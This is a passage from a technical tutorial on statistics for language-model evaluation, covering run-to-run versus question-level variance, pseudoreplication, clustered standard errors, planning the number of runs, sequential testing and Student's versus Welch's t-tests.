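That is more than five times the standard error for the same tasks. A single run would have given a standard error of 2.2 points, so the other nine runs reduced it very little, and infinitely many runs would still leave it at 1.85. Attempting 1,000 tasks once each would reduce it to 1.5 points with a fifth of the answers.

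As a general rule, a developer who wants her results to generalize should spread a fixed number of answers over as many questions as possible, and repeat questions only when she runs out of new ones (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*). If the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance, asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each.

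If she had pooled all 5,000 answers, the usual formula would have given a standard error of √(0.232 / 5,000), or 0.68 points. This is about twice the correct figure for the same tasks and about a third of the correct figure for new ones.

Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same thing in real data. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems. When they used intervals that allowed for the choice of problems, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard.

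The 1.1 points in the worked example is an estimate from only ten run totals. Wang points out that the answers to individual questions contain much more information about run-to-run noise. The developer can calculate the variance of the K answers to each question (dividing by K − 1), average it over the questions, and divide by N. In Wang's simulation of 100 coin-flip questions with five answers each, the noise estimate from the five run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The question-level method assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others, which is reasonable for sampled answers but, as Wang notes, not for training seeds.

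### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the between-question share of the total variance:

ρ = Var(x) / ( Var(x) + E[σᵢ²] )

In the worked example this ratio is 0.171 / 0.232 = 0.74, which is also the correlation between two answers to the same question. A repeated answer is as informative as an answer to a new question when the ratio is zero, and adds no information when it is one, because the model then always gets the same result on a given question.

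The intraclass correlation also gives the size of the mistake in pooling. Counting K answers per question as independent understates the variance for new questions by a factor of

1 + (K − 1)ρ

which survey statisticians call the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in models' answers, credits it to Kish. For ten answers and a correlation of 0.74 it is 7.7, so the 5,000 answers are worth only about 650 answers to separate questions.

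The intraclass correlation varies a good deal between real benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 0.74 across models. On average, the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs for repetition to average out. Even unlimited runs could have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Repetition helps far more in Miller's evenly spread example, where the intraclass correlation is just 1/3. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures or on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty.

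Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on most questions. On FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it solved 6.6% of the 26 questions.

Estimates of the correlation from a few repeats are too high. For GPT-4o on that hardest level, the estimate was 0.43 with two trials, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. The formula Mustahsan and colleagues use explains this more directly than the cause they give, regression to the mean. They estimate the between-question variance as the plain variance of the questions' average scores, which with K trials includes an extra E[σᵢ²] / K from chance. For a true correlation of 0.30, this would produce estimates of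 about 0.48 with two trials and 0.36 with eight, close to the reported ones. Wang's correction subtracts this extra variance, which matters because adding more questions doesn't remove the bias.

A fall in the intraclass correlation is a poor test of whether an improvement is real, although Mustahsan and colleagues recommend distrusting improvements on that basis when one agent replaces another inside a larger system. In their FRAMES results, GPT-5 with web search scored 77.3% with a correlation of 0.50, and GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5% with 0.74. GPT-5's answers did vary more from trial to trial, but most of the fall in the correlation came from the questions differing less in difficulty for GPT-5, with a between-question variance of 0.088 compared with 0.174 for GPT-4o. On those 50 questions, with 64 trials each, the 13.8-point gain is about 20 standard errors, so the lower correlation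 doesn't make it doubtful. Low consistency may still be a good reason not to deploy an agent.

### Training runs and evaluation runs

Fine-tuning adds training noise to the evaluation noise. If the developer trains S seeds and evaluates each checkpoint R times on the same questions, the squared standard error of the recipe's mean score is

SE² = (training variance / S) + (evaluation variance / (S × R))

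Suppose the spread between checkpoints is 2 points, the spread between evaluation runs of one checkpoint is 1 point, and the developer can do ten evaluation runs.

- One seed evaluated ten times: √(4/1 + 1/10) = 2.0 points
- Five seeds evaluated twice each: √(4/5 + 1/10) = 0.95 points
- Ten seeds evaluated once each: √(4/10 + 1/10) = 0.71 points

With one seed, no number of evaluation runs can bring the standard error below 2 points. The developer wouldn't notice this from her ten scores, which would have a spread of about 1 point. Dividing that by √10 would give her a standard error of 0.32, less than a sixth of the real one.

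Suppose she compares two recipes that are equally good. She trains one checkpoint with each, evaluates each checkpoint ten times, and compares the two sets of scores with a t-test. With these spreads, the test would find a significant difference about three times in four. The two checkpoints probably do differ, but she would be wrong to attribute the difference to the recipes.

The size of the training variance has to be measured. The Greek models had a spread of 4.4 points between training runs, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos put at roughly twice the error from having drawn 1,000 particular questions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which tests a way to train models on mathematics without an answer key, reports a much smaller spread of 0.3 points between three training runs, while repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints had spreads of 0.2 to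 1.2 points. Extra seeds would matter less in a case like that. However, three runs are weak evidence for a small spread, since the chi-square calculation used for the Greek seeds gives a range from 0.2 to 1.9 points here.

Changing the training seed also shifts results on many questions together. In the Greek project, changing only the seed cut one model's accuracy on logic questions whose answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%. Wang's question-by-question estimate fails for training seeds because it assumes that random variation is independent across questions, so it badly understates how much a new seed can change the total score.

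Snapshots saved during one training run have the same problem as repeated evaluations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into interpretable pieces. It covers four variants, with three seeds per variant and nine snapshots per training run, for 108 scores per metric. Each variant's 27 scores come from only three training runs, so the paper separates variation between variants from variation between seeds and between snapshots.

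The formula above holds the questions fixed. To claim that the recipe helps on questions of this kind, we also have to account for the variance from the choice of questions. Much of that variance cancels when we test both recipes on the same questions, which is the advantage of comparing conditions question by question.

### False replication

Pseudoreplication is the scientific term for treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things. *GYROval* traces the term to Hurlbert. In language-model evaluation, it usually means counting repeated answers to one question as answers to different questions.

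*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences. Developers often run small benchmarks many times. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for instance, ran the 30 questions of a mathematics competition ten times. If two perfectly repeatable models disagree on ten questions, with the old model right on seven and the new one right on three, McNemar's exact test on those ten disagreements gives p = 0.34.

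If the developer runs everything five times and counts every answer separately, the disagreements become 35 against 15, and p falls to 0.007. With ten runs they are 70 against 30, and p is 0.00008. She can make the p-value as small as she likes by adding runs, even though she has learned nothing since the first one.

Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging the runs for each question and then testing the averages, with one number per question. Real models are not perfectly repeatable, so extra runs still make each average less noisy, but they don't increase the number of questions.

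Mustahsan and colleagues say that pooling trials violates independence, but the standard-error formula they recommend divides by the total number of answers. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, with 50 questions and 64 trials each, that formula would give an interval of about ±1.5 points. The interval in their results table is ±8.5 points, which is consistent with a calculation from the 50 question averages.

A less obvious version appears in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2025), a paper about self-reflection, which means asking a model to review and revise its own answer. They compared 32 configurations of ten models on 100 questions from Math500, a mathematics benchmark. They report that all but 26 of the 496 possible pairs differed significantly at the 1% level, which is surprisingly many for a test of 100 questions.

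According to the appendix, Butler and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of each configuration's answers. Drawing a bootstrap sample from 100 answers means picking 100 at random, putting each back before the next pick, so that some answers appear more than once and others not at all. They calculated the accuracy of each sample, then used Welch's t-tests to compare one configuration's 100 accuracies with another's.

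Bootstrapping is a sound way to estimate the standard error of an accuracy. For a configuration that scored 80%, the resampled accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, which is already the standard error. But a t-test treats the resampled accuracies as independent observations and divides their variance by the number of resamples, which shrinks the standard error a second time, from 4 points to 0.4.

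If two configurations scored 80% and 82% and are treated as separate samples, their difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The test statistic is 2 / 5.5 = 0.36, which is far from significant. With 100 bootstrap samples per configuration, Welch's test would typically give about 3.6 and a p-value below 0.001. Ten bootstrap samples would give about 1.1, and 10,000 would give 36. The analyst chooses the number of bootstrap samples, and increasing it raises the test statistic even though the models answer no more questions.

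So the p-values are not evidence that the configurations differ, though some clearly do. Amazon's Nova Micro, a small model, went from 22% to 71% with a single round of reflection, a rise of about eight standard errors. But Claude Sonnet 3.7's rise from 86% with one round to 88% with three could easily be chance. Butler and colleagues cite further tests as confirmation, including one that found 71% of the pairs significantly different. If those tests also used the resampled accuracies, as seems likely from the description, they have the same fault.

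A correct bootstrap resamples the questions, calculates the difference between two configurations each time, and takes the middle 95% of those differences as the confidence interval. Using more bootstrap samples makes the ends of the interval more stable without making it narrower.

### Questions that come in groups

Even distinct questions may not be separate observations. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of them wrong. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Statisticians call a group of questions that share a passage or problem a cluster.

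Miller adjusts the standard error by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j that share a cluster. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

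Suppose a toy benchmark has two passages with two questions on each, and the model gets both questions right on one passage and both wrong on the other. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it. If we ignore the clusters, and divide by n rather than n − 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the squared standard error is 4 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.0625. Each passage contributes two ordered pairs of questions whose deviations from the mean have a product of 0.25, so the extra term for clustering is also 4 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.0625. The clustered standard error is √(0.0625 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.35, the same as for two independent questions.

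Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The design effect explains the differences. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 means its variance is 3.5 times as large, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28 for clusters of ten. Its 2,500 questions carry as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. RACE-H, another reading test, has only three or four questions per passage and a correlation of about 0.09, so clustering has little effect.

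Repeated answers, paraphrases and translations can go into one cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models that start to misbehave broadly, puts each prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to any of them into a single cluster. This grouping reduces one set of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters. For one measurement, counting every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

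Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. For 11 to 20 clusters, it gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for a test at the 5% threshold. A benchmark with thousands of questions about a dozen documents is in that range, and its developer would gain more from adding a new document than from adding another thousand questions about the old ones.

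## How many runs to collect

The developer ran each prompt five times and got a p-value of 0.08, which didn't settle whether the new prompt helps. To avoid an inconclusive result, she should calculate the number of runs before she starts. The calculation requires the smallest difference she cares about, the spread of the scores, the false positive rate she will accept and the power she wants.

### The smallest difference that matters

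She should plan to detect the smallest difference that would change what she does. If she would adopt the new prompt for a gain of 2 points but not for 1, she plans for 2. Choosing that difference is a practical judgment rather than a statistical one, and people often use the difference they hope to find. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes a survey of 40 cancer trials. In eight, the investigators had assumed that one treatment would double the median survival or the median time without disease, which let them plan for only 30 to 50 patients per treatment. A trial that small would usually miss a treatment that lengthened survival by a quarter.

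Choosing the number of runs based on a difference already seen in some data is also risky. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times. When they compared averages of only three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Using the widest gaps they saw between two agents on the same model, they calculated that detecting the difference would take 39 runs per agent on one model and 113 on another. But they picked those gaps after seeing the scores, so the true gaps are probably smaller and would take more runs to detect. They advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

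### The formula

The spread usually comes from a pilot, a small set of runs made before the main experiment. Suppose the pilot gives 1.5 points, the median on SWE-bench Verified. By convention, the false positive rate is 5% and the power is 80%, which means accepting that one real improvement in five of the planned size will go undetected. The number of runs per group is then

n = 2 × ( (z₁ + z₂) × spread / difference )²

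where z₁ = 1.96 for a false positive rate of 5% and z₂ = 0.84 for a power of 80%.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between two means of n runs each, which is spread × √(2/n). An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would exceed that cut-off only half the time. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 × spread × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

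Detecting a difference of 2 points requires n = 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, rounded up to 9 runs per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 1)² = 35.3, rounded up to 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Since 2 × 2.80² is nearly 16, the number of runs per group is about 16 × spread² / difference², a shortcut that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use.

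Stricter standards require more runs. For the 2-point difference, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate 14 runs per group at a 1% threshold and 20 at 0.1%. Keeping the 5% threshold but raising the power to 95% takes 15.

### Checking the published run counts

Bjarnason and colleagues used the same formula to calculate group sizes for the smallest, median and largest spreads they measured. In the table below, the first number in each cell is theirs. The second is the number of runs needed for 80% power with an ordinary t-test, which estimates the spread from the runs themselves.

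| Spread of single runs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 / 9 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| 1.5 points | 36 / 37 | 9 / 10 | 2 / 3 |
| 1.8 points | 51 / 52 | 13 / 14 | 3 / 4 |

The cut-off of 1.96 is correct only when the spread of scores is known. The t-test estimates the spread from the runs, so it needs a higher cut-off, which lowers its power. With nine runs per group, the cut-off is 2.12 and the power is about 76% instead of 80%, a small loss. With two runs per group, the cut-off is 4.30, and a test planned to detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time, at a spread of 1.5 points, detects it about 45% of the time.

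The entry of one run per group would leave the developer with no estimate of the noise, because calculating a standard deviation from one score means dividing by n − 1 = 0. One run each can be enough if she already knows the spread from earlier work and assumes that her change didn't affect it. In practice she can take the formula's answer, add one or two runs, and never plan for fewer than three.

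### When the pilot is wrong

The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the spread, so an error in the pilot's estimate of the spread can change the plan a lot. The developer's five runs of the old prompt had a spread of 1.58 points, which means she needs 10 runs per group to detect a 2-point difference. But the chi-square calculation used earlier for the Greek fine-tunes gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 4.5 points for the true spread, so she could need anywhere from 4 to about 80 runs per group.

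Small pilots also tend to underestimate the spread, which leads to planning too few runs. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of five-run pilots underestimate it, and about one in six do so by at least 40%. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), works through a case where the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations. A one-sided test needs 17 runs per group, but someone whose pilot underestimates the spread by 40% would plan only 7. The experiment would then detect the difference slightly less than half the time.

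Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. Twenty pilot runs with a spread of 1.58 points would narrow the developer's range to between 6 and 21 runs per group, but the pilot would be as large as the experiment it was meant to plan. She could instead plan for a pessimistic spread, which needs fewer pilot runs. From five runs, she can be 80% confident that the true spread is below about 2.5 points, and planning for that value gives 24 runs per group. For evaluation noise, she can also use Wang's more precise question-by-question estimate.

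### Dividing the runs when spreads differ

The formula assumes that both conditions have the same spread. If they don't, the standard error of the difference is

√( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest when the group sizes are in proportion to the spreads:

n₁ / n₂ = s₁ / s₂

An extra run reduces a group's term by about s²/n². Moving a run from one group to the other therefore helps as long as this reduction is larger in the group that receives the run. At the best division the two reductions are equal, which means s₁/n₁ = s₂/n₂.

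Suppose the old model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the new model's have a standard deviation of 3, and the developer can do 20 runs in total. With ten runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between the mean scores is √(1/10 + 9/10) = 1.0 point. With five runs of the old model and 15 of the new, it falls to √(1/5 + 9/15) = 0.89, which would take about 25 runs to match with equal groups. With 15 runs of the old model and five of the new, it rises to 1.37. The developer can therefore choose unequal groups deliberately, provided that she uses a test that allows for unequal variances.

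Giving more runs to the noisier condition saves little unless the spreads are very different. If one spread is 1.5 times the other, the best division saves only 4% of the runs, and if one is twice the other, it saves 10%. A small pilot may also fail to show which condition is noisier. When Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a learning algorithm with five seeds each, the spreads were 1,341 and 990 reward points. With ten seeds each, they were 1,086 and 1,454. Dividing the runs according to the five-seed results would probably have given more to the wrong version. Equal groups are a sensible default unless there is good evidence that one spread is at least twice the other.

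Group sizes may also differ because the developer already has many runs of the old condition. If she has 40 and both groups have a spread of 1.5 points, the same approximation gives 5 new runs for a 2-point difference, instead of 9. More old runs wouldn't reduce that number further, because the noise in the new group's mean would remain. The old runs also have to be comparable to the new ones, which they may not be if the provider has updated the model since.

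### When retraining is too expensive

Repeating an evaluation run ten times is often practical, but repeating a training run that many times often isn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to improving trained models with reinforcement learning, puts the spread between seeds at about 5 points. With that spread, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 training runs per recipe, a gain of 3 takes 44, and a gain of 2 takes 99. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose Greek fine-tunes varied by 4.4 points between seeds, calculated that 90% power required about 11 training runs per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

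If the developer can do a few training runs, the first extra ones narrow the confidence interval most. In *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Evaluating each model more often is a poor substitute for more training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares learning agents with and without memory, finds that three evaluations per training run reduce the seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36.

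Choosing a less noisy measure can save far more runs. In the same experiment, detecting a 5-point difference took 9 seeds with a score averaged over all of training, but 369 with a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because five points mean different things on the two measures, but reducing each training run to a yes or no clearly discards a lot of information.

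If the developer can train only one model per recipe, she can still compare the two checkpoints, which may be all she needs to decide which to deploy.

To draw conclusions about the recipe from single training runs, she needs another way to estimate the spread between seeds. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose estimating it without training more models, by using the spread in scores across the last few checkpoints of one training run. They trained 20 language models with about a billion parameters each from scratch, varying only the random starting weights in ten of them and only the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between the finished models. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights (an R² of 0.82)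 and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

This makes checkpoint noise a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise are the same size. Seed noise could be three times as large as checkpoint noise on every benchmark and the correlation would still be perfect. To use checkpoint noise in the formula, the developer needs a conversion factor from a recipe she has trained several times, and she has to assume that the same factor applies to the new one.

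She also has to assume that the last checkpoints fluctuate around a stable level. That is plausible late in a long pretraining run, the case Heineman and colleagues studied, but a short fine-tune may still be improving when it ends. She also can't tell from the smooth checkpoints of one successful run whether another seed would have failed, as one of the three Greek models apparently did.

Even measuring the checkpoint noise takes many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues report that 20 are enough to estimate it to within 20% of its true value on 34 of 39 benchmarks. But they drew those 20 from the same 30 checkpoints they used to define the true value, which overstates the agreement. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20% of the true standard deviation about 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 50 checkpoints. Neighbouring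 checkpoints share most of their training, so their scores may not be independent.

A developer can still use a standard deviation estimated elsewhere to work out how large a difference must be to be significant. If she assumes a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the difference between two single training runs must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. Evaluating extra checkpoints from those runs doesn't lower this threshold.

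### Adding runs until the result is significant

Repeatedly adding runs and testing again until the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate above 5%, because each test is another chance to get a significant result when the scores haven't shifted. For example, an evaluator might get a p-value of 0.08 after five runs per prompt, make five more and test again, stopping if the p-value is below 0.05 and continuing otherwise.

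Pocock calculated how much repeated testing raises the overall false-positive rate when the tests come after equal batches of data. His figures assume the spread is known, but he found broadly similar results in other cases. The last column gives the stricter threshold that keeps the overall rate at 5% when applied at every test.

| Number of tests | False positives if each test uses 0.05 | Threshold that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
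|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |

Five tests at the 5% level on separate data would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate is lower when someone adds runs and retests all the data each time, because each test reuses the earlier data, but it keeps rising with more tests. Someone who never stops testing is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the two conditions are identical.

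In *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, Szucs (2016) simulated a researcher who starts with six observations and repeats a t-test after each new one. The false positive rate passed 10% by the tenth observation and 15% by the sixteenth.

Pocock applies his correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned analyses. At the third analysis, the response rates were 45% and 47%. At the fifth, they were 34% and 53%, with a p-value of about 0.04. This would count as significant if the earlier analyses were ignored, but it doesn't meet the threshold of 0.0158 for five analyses, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

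The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If the developer wants the option of stopping early, she can use a sequential test, which adjusts the thresholds for repeated testing. Pocock's method requires her to set the number of tests beforehand. At 80% power, a plan with five tests needs about 23% more runs than a fixed one if it never stops early. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first test and relaxes towards the usual threshold at the last, which adds fewer runs to the maximum. In one example from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding a single early test raised the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519, depending on the stopping rule. Other methods, called anytime-valid, allow a test after every result, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient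 ways to evaluate models.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to benchmark questions instead of repeated runs. It compared 1,000 pairs of models that interpret images, adding questions in batches and stopping once a difference was significant. Stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models differed by more than 2 points. Pairs that differed by less than 1.2 points typically needed the whole benchmark. Pocock's method assumes independent observations and a roughly normal test statistic, so the adjusted thresholds are approximate with only three or four runs per group.

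None of this fixes the test the developer already ran without a plan, but she can treat her first ten runs as a pilot, calculate a group size from them, and then test only the new runs. At a spread of 1.58 points, she would need at least 11 new runs of each prompt.

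## Comparing two sets of runs: Student's and Welch's t-tests

The developer's completed runs give her two groups of scores. To test whether their means differ, she divides the observed difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution. Student's and Welch's t-tests both work this way, but they estimate the standard error differently. When the groups differ in both size and spread, the two tests can lead to opposite conclusions.

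Both tests require independent observations, so a claim about a training recipe needs one score per training run. Unlike a question-by-question comparison, neither test uses the fact that both conditions used the same questions.

### The two formulas

Student's t-test assumes that both conditions have the same true spread. ("Student" was the pen name of William Gosset, who published the underlying theory in 1908.) It merges the two sample variances into one estimate, the pooled variance:

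s_p² = ( (n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂² ) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. Each group counts in proportion to its degrees of freedom, so 20 runs weigh nearly five times as much as five runs. The test statistic is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / ( s_p × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and its reference distribution has n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom.

Bernard Welch's version, from 1947, keeps the variances separate:

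t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

This statistic only approximately follows a t distribution. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives the degrees of freedom that make the approximation work:

ν = ( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )² / ( (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) )

The result is usually not a whole number. It is at least the smaller group's degrees of freedom and at most Student's n₁ + n₂ − 2. If nearly all the standard error comes from one group, ν is close to that group's own degrees of freedom, because the estimate of the standard error is then only about as precise as the estimate of that group's spread.

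As an example, take the coding agent that combined Devstral-2 with nano-agent. Bjarnason and colleagues ran it ten times at its recommended temperature, with a mean of 63.5% and a spread of 1.1 points, and ten times at temperature zero, with a mean of 63.8% and a spread of 1.6. Welch's test gives

SE = √(1.1²/10 + 1.6²/10) = √(0.121 + 0.256) = 0.61 points

t = 0.3 / 0.61 = 0.49

ν = 0.377² / (0.121²/9 + 0.256²/9) = 16.0

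The p-value is 0.63. With 16 degrees of freedom, the cut-off is 2.12, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.3 ± 2.12 × 0.61, or −1.0 to 1.6 points. The temperature may make no difference to this agent, but the runs don't rule out an effect of a point in either direction, and showing that the two settings are equivalent would require an equivalence test. The result is much clearer for DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop with the same scaffold, where the standard error is 0.45, t is about 25, and the interval is 10.1 to 11.9 points.

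Student's test on the Devstral-2 runs gives the same standard error and the same t as Welch's, but has 18 degrees of freedom instead of 16, which moves the cut-off from 2.12 to 2.10. The two t statistics are always identical when the groups have equal sizes, however different their spreads. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which compares the effects of interfering with selected and with random neurons in medical language models, adopts Welch's test because the spreads in one case were 0.1994 and 0.0021. It warns that Student's test would give far too many false positives there. But both groups had 500 observations, so Student's t would have been the same, and the cut-off would have changed only in the third decimal place.

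Both tests need only the mean, standard deviation and size of each group, so a reader can apply them to published results. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, used Welch's test to compare language models with people because the earlier human study had published only summary figures.

### How pooling goes wrong

Suppose the developer has 20 runs of an old model, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and five runs of a new one, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The means differ by 2 points. Student's test pools the variances, which gives (19 × 1 + 4 × 9) / 23 = 2.39, or a standard deviation of 1.55 for both groups. Its standard error for the difference in means is then 1.55 × √(1/20 + 1/5) = 0.77. Welch's test keeps the variances separate, and its standard error is √(1/20 + 9/5) = 1.36.

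The table shows the full results for this case, and for the reverse case in which the larger group is the noisier one.

| Runs and spreads | Test | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs, spread 1; 5 runs, spread 3 | Student | 0.77 | 2.59 | 23 | 0.02 |
| 20 runs, spread 1; 5 runs, spread 3 | Welch | 1.36 | 1.47 | 4.2 | 0.21 |
| 20 runs, spread 3; 5 runs, spread 1 | Student | 1.38 | 1.45 | 23 | 0.16 |
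| 20 runs, spread 3; 5 runs, spread 1 | Welch | 0.81 | 2.48 | 20.5 | 0.02 |

A little algebra explains the pattern. If we ignore the difference between n and n − 1, the squared standard error from pooling is

s₁²/n₂ + s₂²/n₁

This is Welch's formula with the group sizes swapped, which makes no difference when the sizes are equal. Here, pooling in effect divides the erratic model's variance by 20, the number of runs of the steady model.

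In the first case Student's test produces too many false positives. If the true spreads are 1 and 3, the scores follow a bell curve and the means are equal, it finds a significant difference about 27% of the time at the 5% threshold, while Welch's test does so about 5% of the time. In the reverse case Student's test misses real differences. Its false positive rate is well under 1%, but it detects a true difference of 2 points only about one time in five, compared with about two times in three for Welch's test.

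The first case is more likely in practice, because developers usually have many runs of their established setup and only a few of an expensive new one, and the new one may well be less stable.

### Welch's test as the default

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) argue in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* that equal variances are rare in psychology. They also argue that Welch's test controls false positives better than Student's when variances differ, and loses little compared with Student's when they are equal.

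Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) ran the most relevant simulations for repeated training runs in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They compared six tests on bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on the real scores of two learning algorithms, each trained 192 times. Welch's test always had a slightly lower false positive rate than Student's. They recommend Welch's test, with a stricter threshold such as 1% when the shape of the score distribution is in doubt. But all their comparisons used groups of equal size, where pooling the variances does little harm, so their results understate the problems with Student's test when group sizes differ.

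Their power tables also show what Welch's test costs. When the true difference was two standard deviations and the spreads were equal, the results were:

| Runs per group | Student detects | Welch detects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 37% |
| 5 | 79% | 77% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |

With three runs per group, the two sample spreads often differ a lot by chance. Welch's degrees of freedom then fall from 4 towards 2, and the two-sided 5% cut-off for t rises from 2.78 towards 4.30, which makes a real shift harder to detect. This loss of power nearly disappears with five runs per group.

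Some statisticians object to using Welch's test by default. Simulations from the dataset for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (2025) confirm that the test keeps its false positive rate near 5% when scores are bell-shaped, but show that the rate is higher when scores are skewed and the groups have different sizes. Curtis warns in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, a message to users of the statistics program R, that Welch's test can produce extremely low p-values in realistic situations, and suggests switching to Student's.

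The likely mechanism is relevant to fine-tuning. If a condition usually scores well but occasionally very badly, a small group of its runs may include no bad ones, which makes the group's mean too high and its spread too small. Welch's test estimates that condition's noise from the small group alone. Student's test pools the spread of both groups, which may help if the larger group includes some bad runs, but pooling also causes the 27% false positive rate above. Adding runs to the small group addresses the problem directly.

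The 2025 dataset's description also argues that conditions with different variances but equal means are implausible, so the false positive rate in that case matters little. This is less convincing for model evaluations, where a lower temperature or a different grader could plausibly change the spread of scores without changing the mean. Even a developer who is sure that the means differ still needs a correct standard error to estimate the size of the difference.

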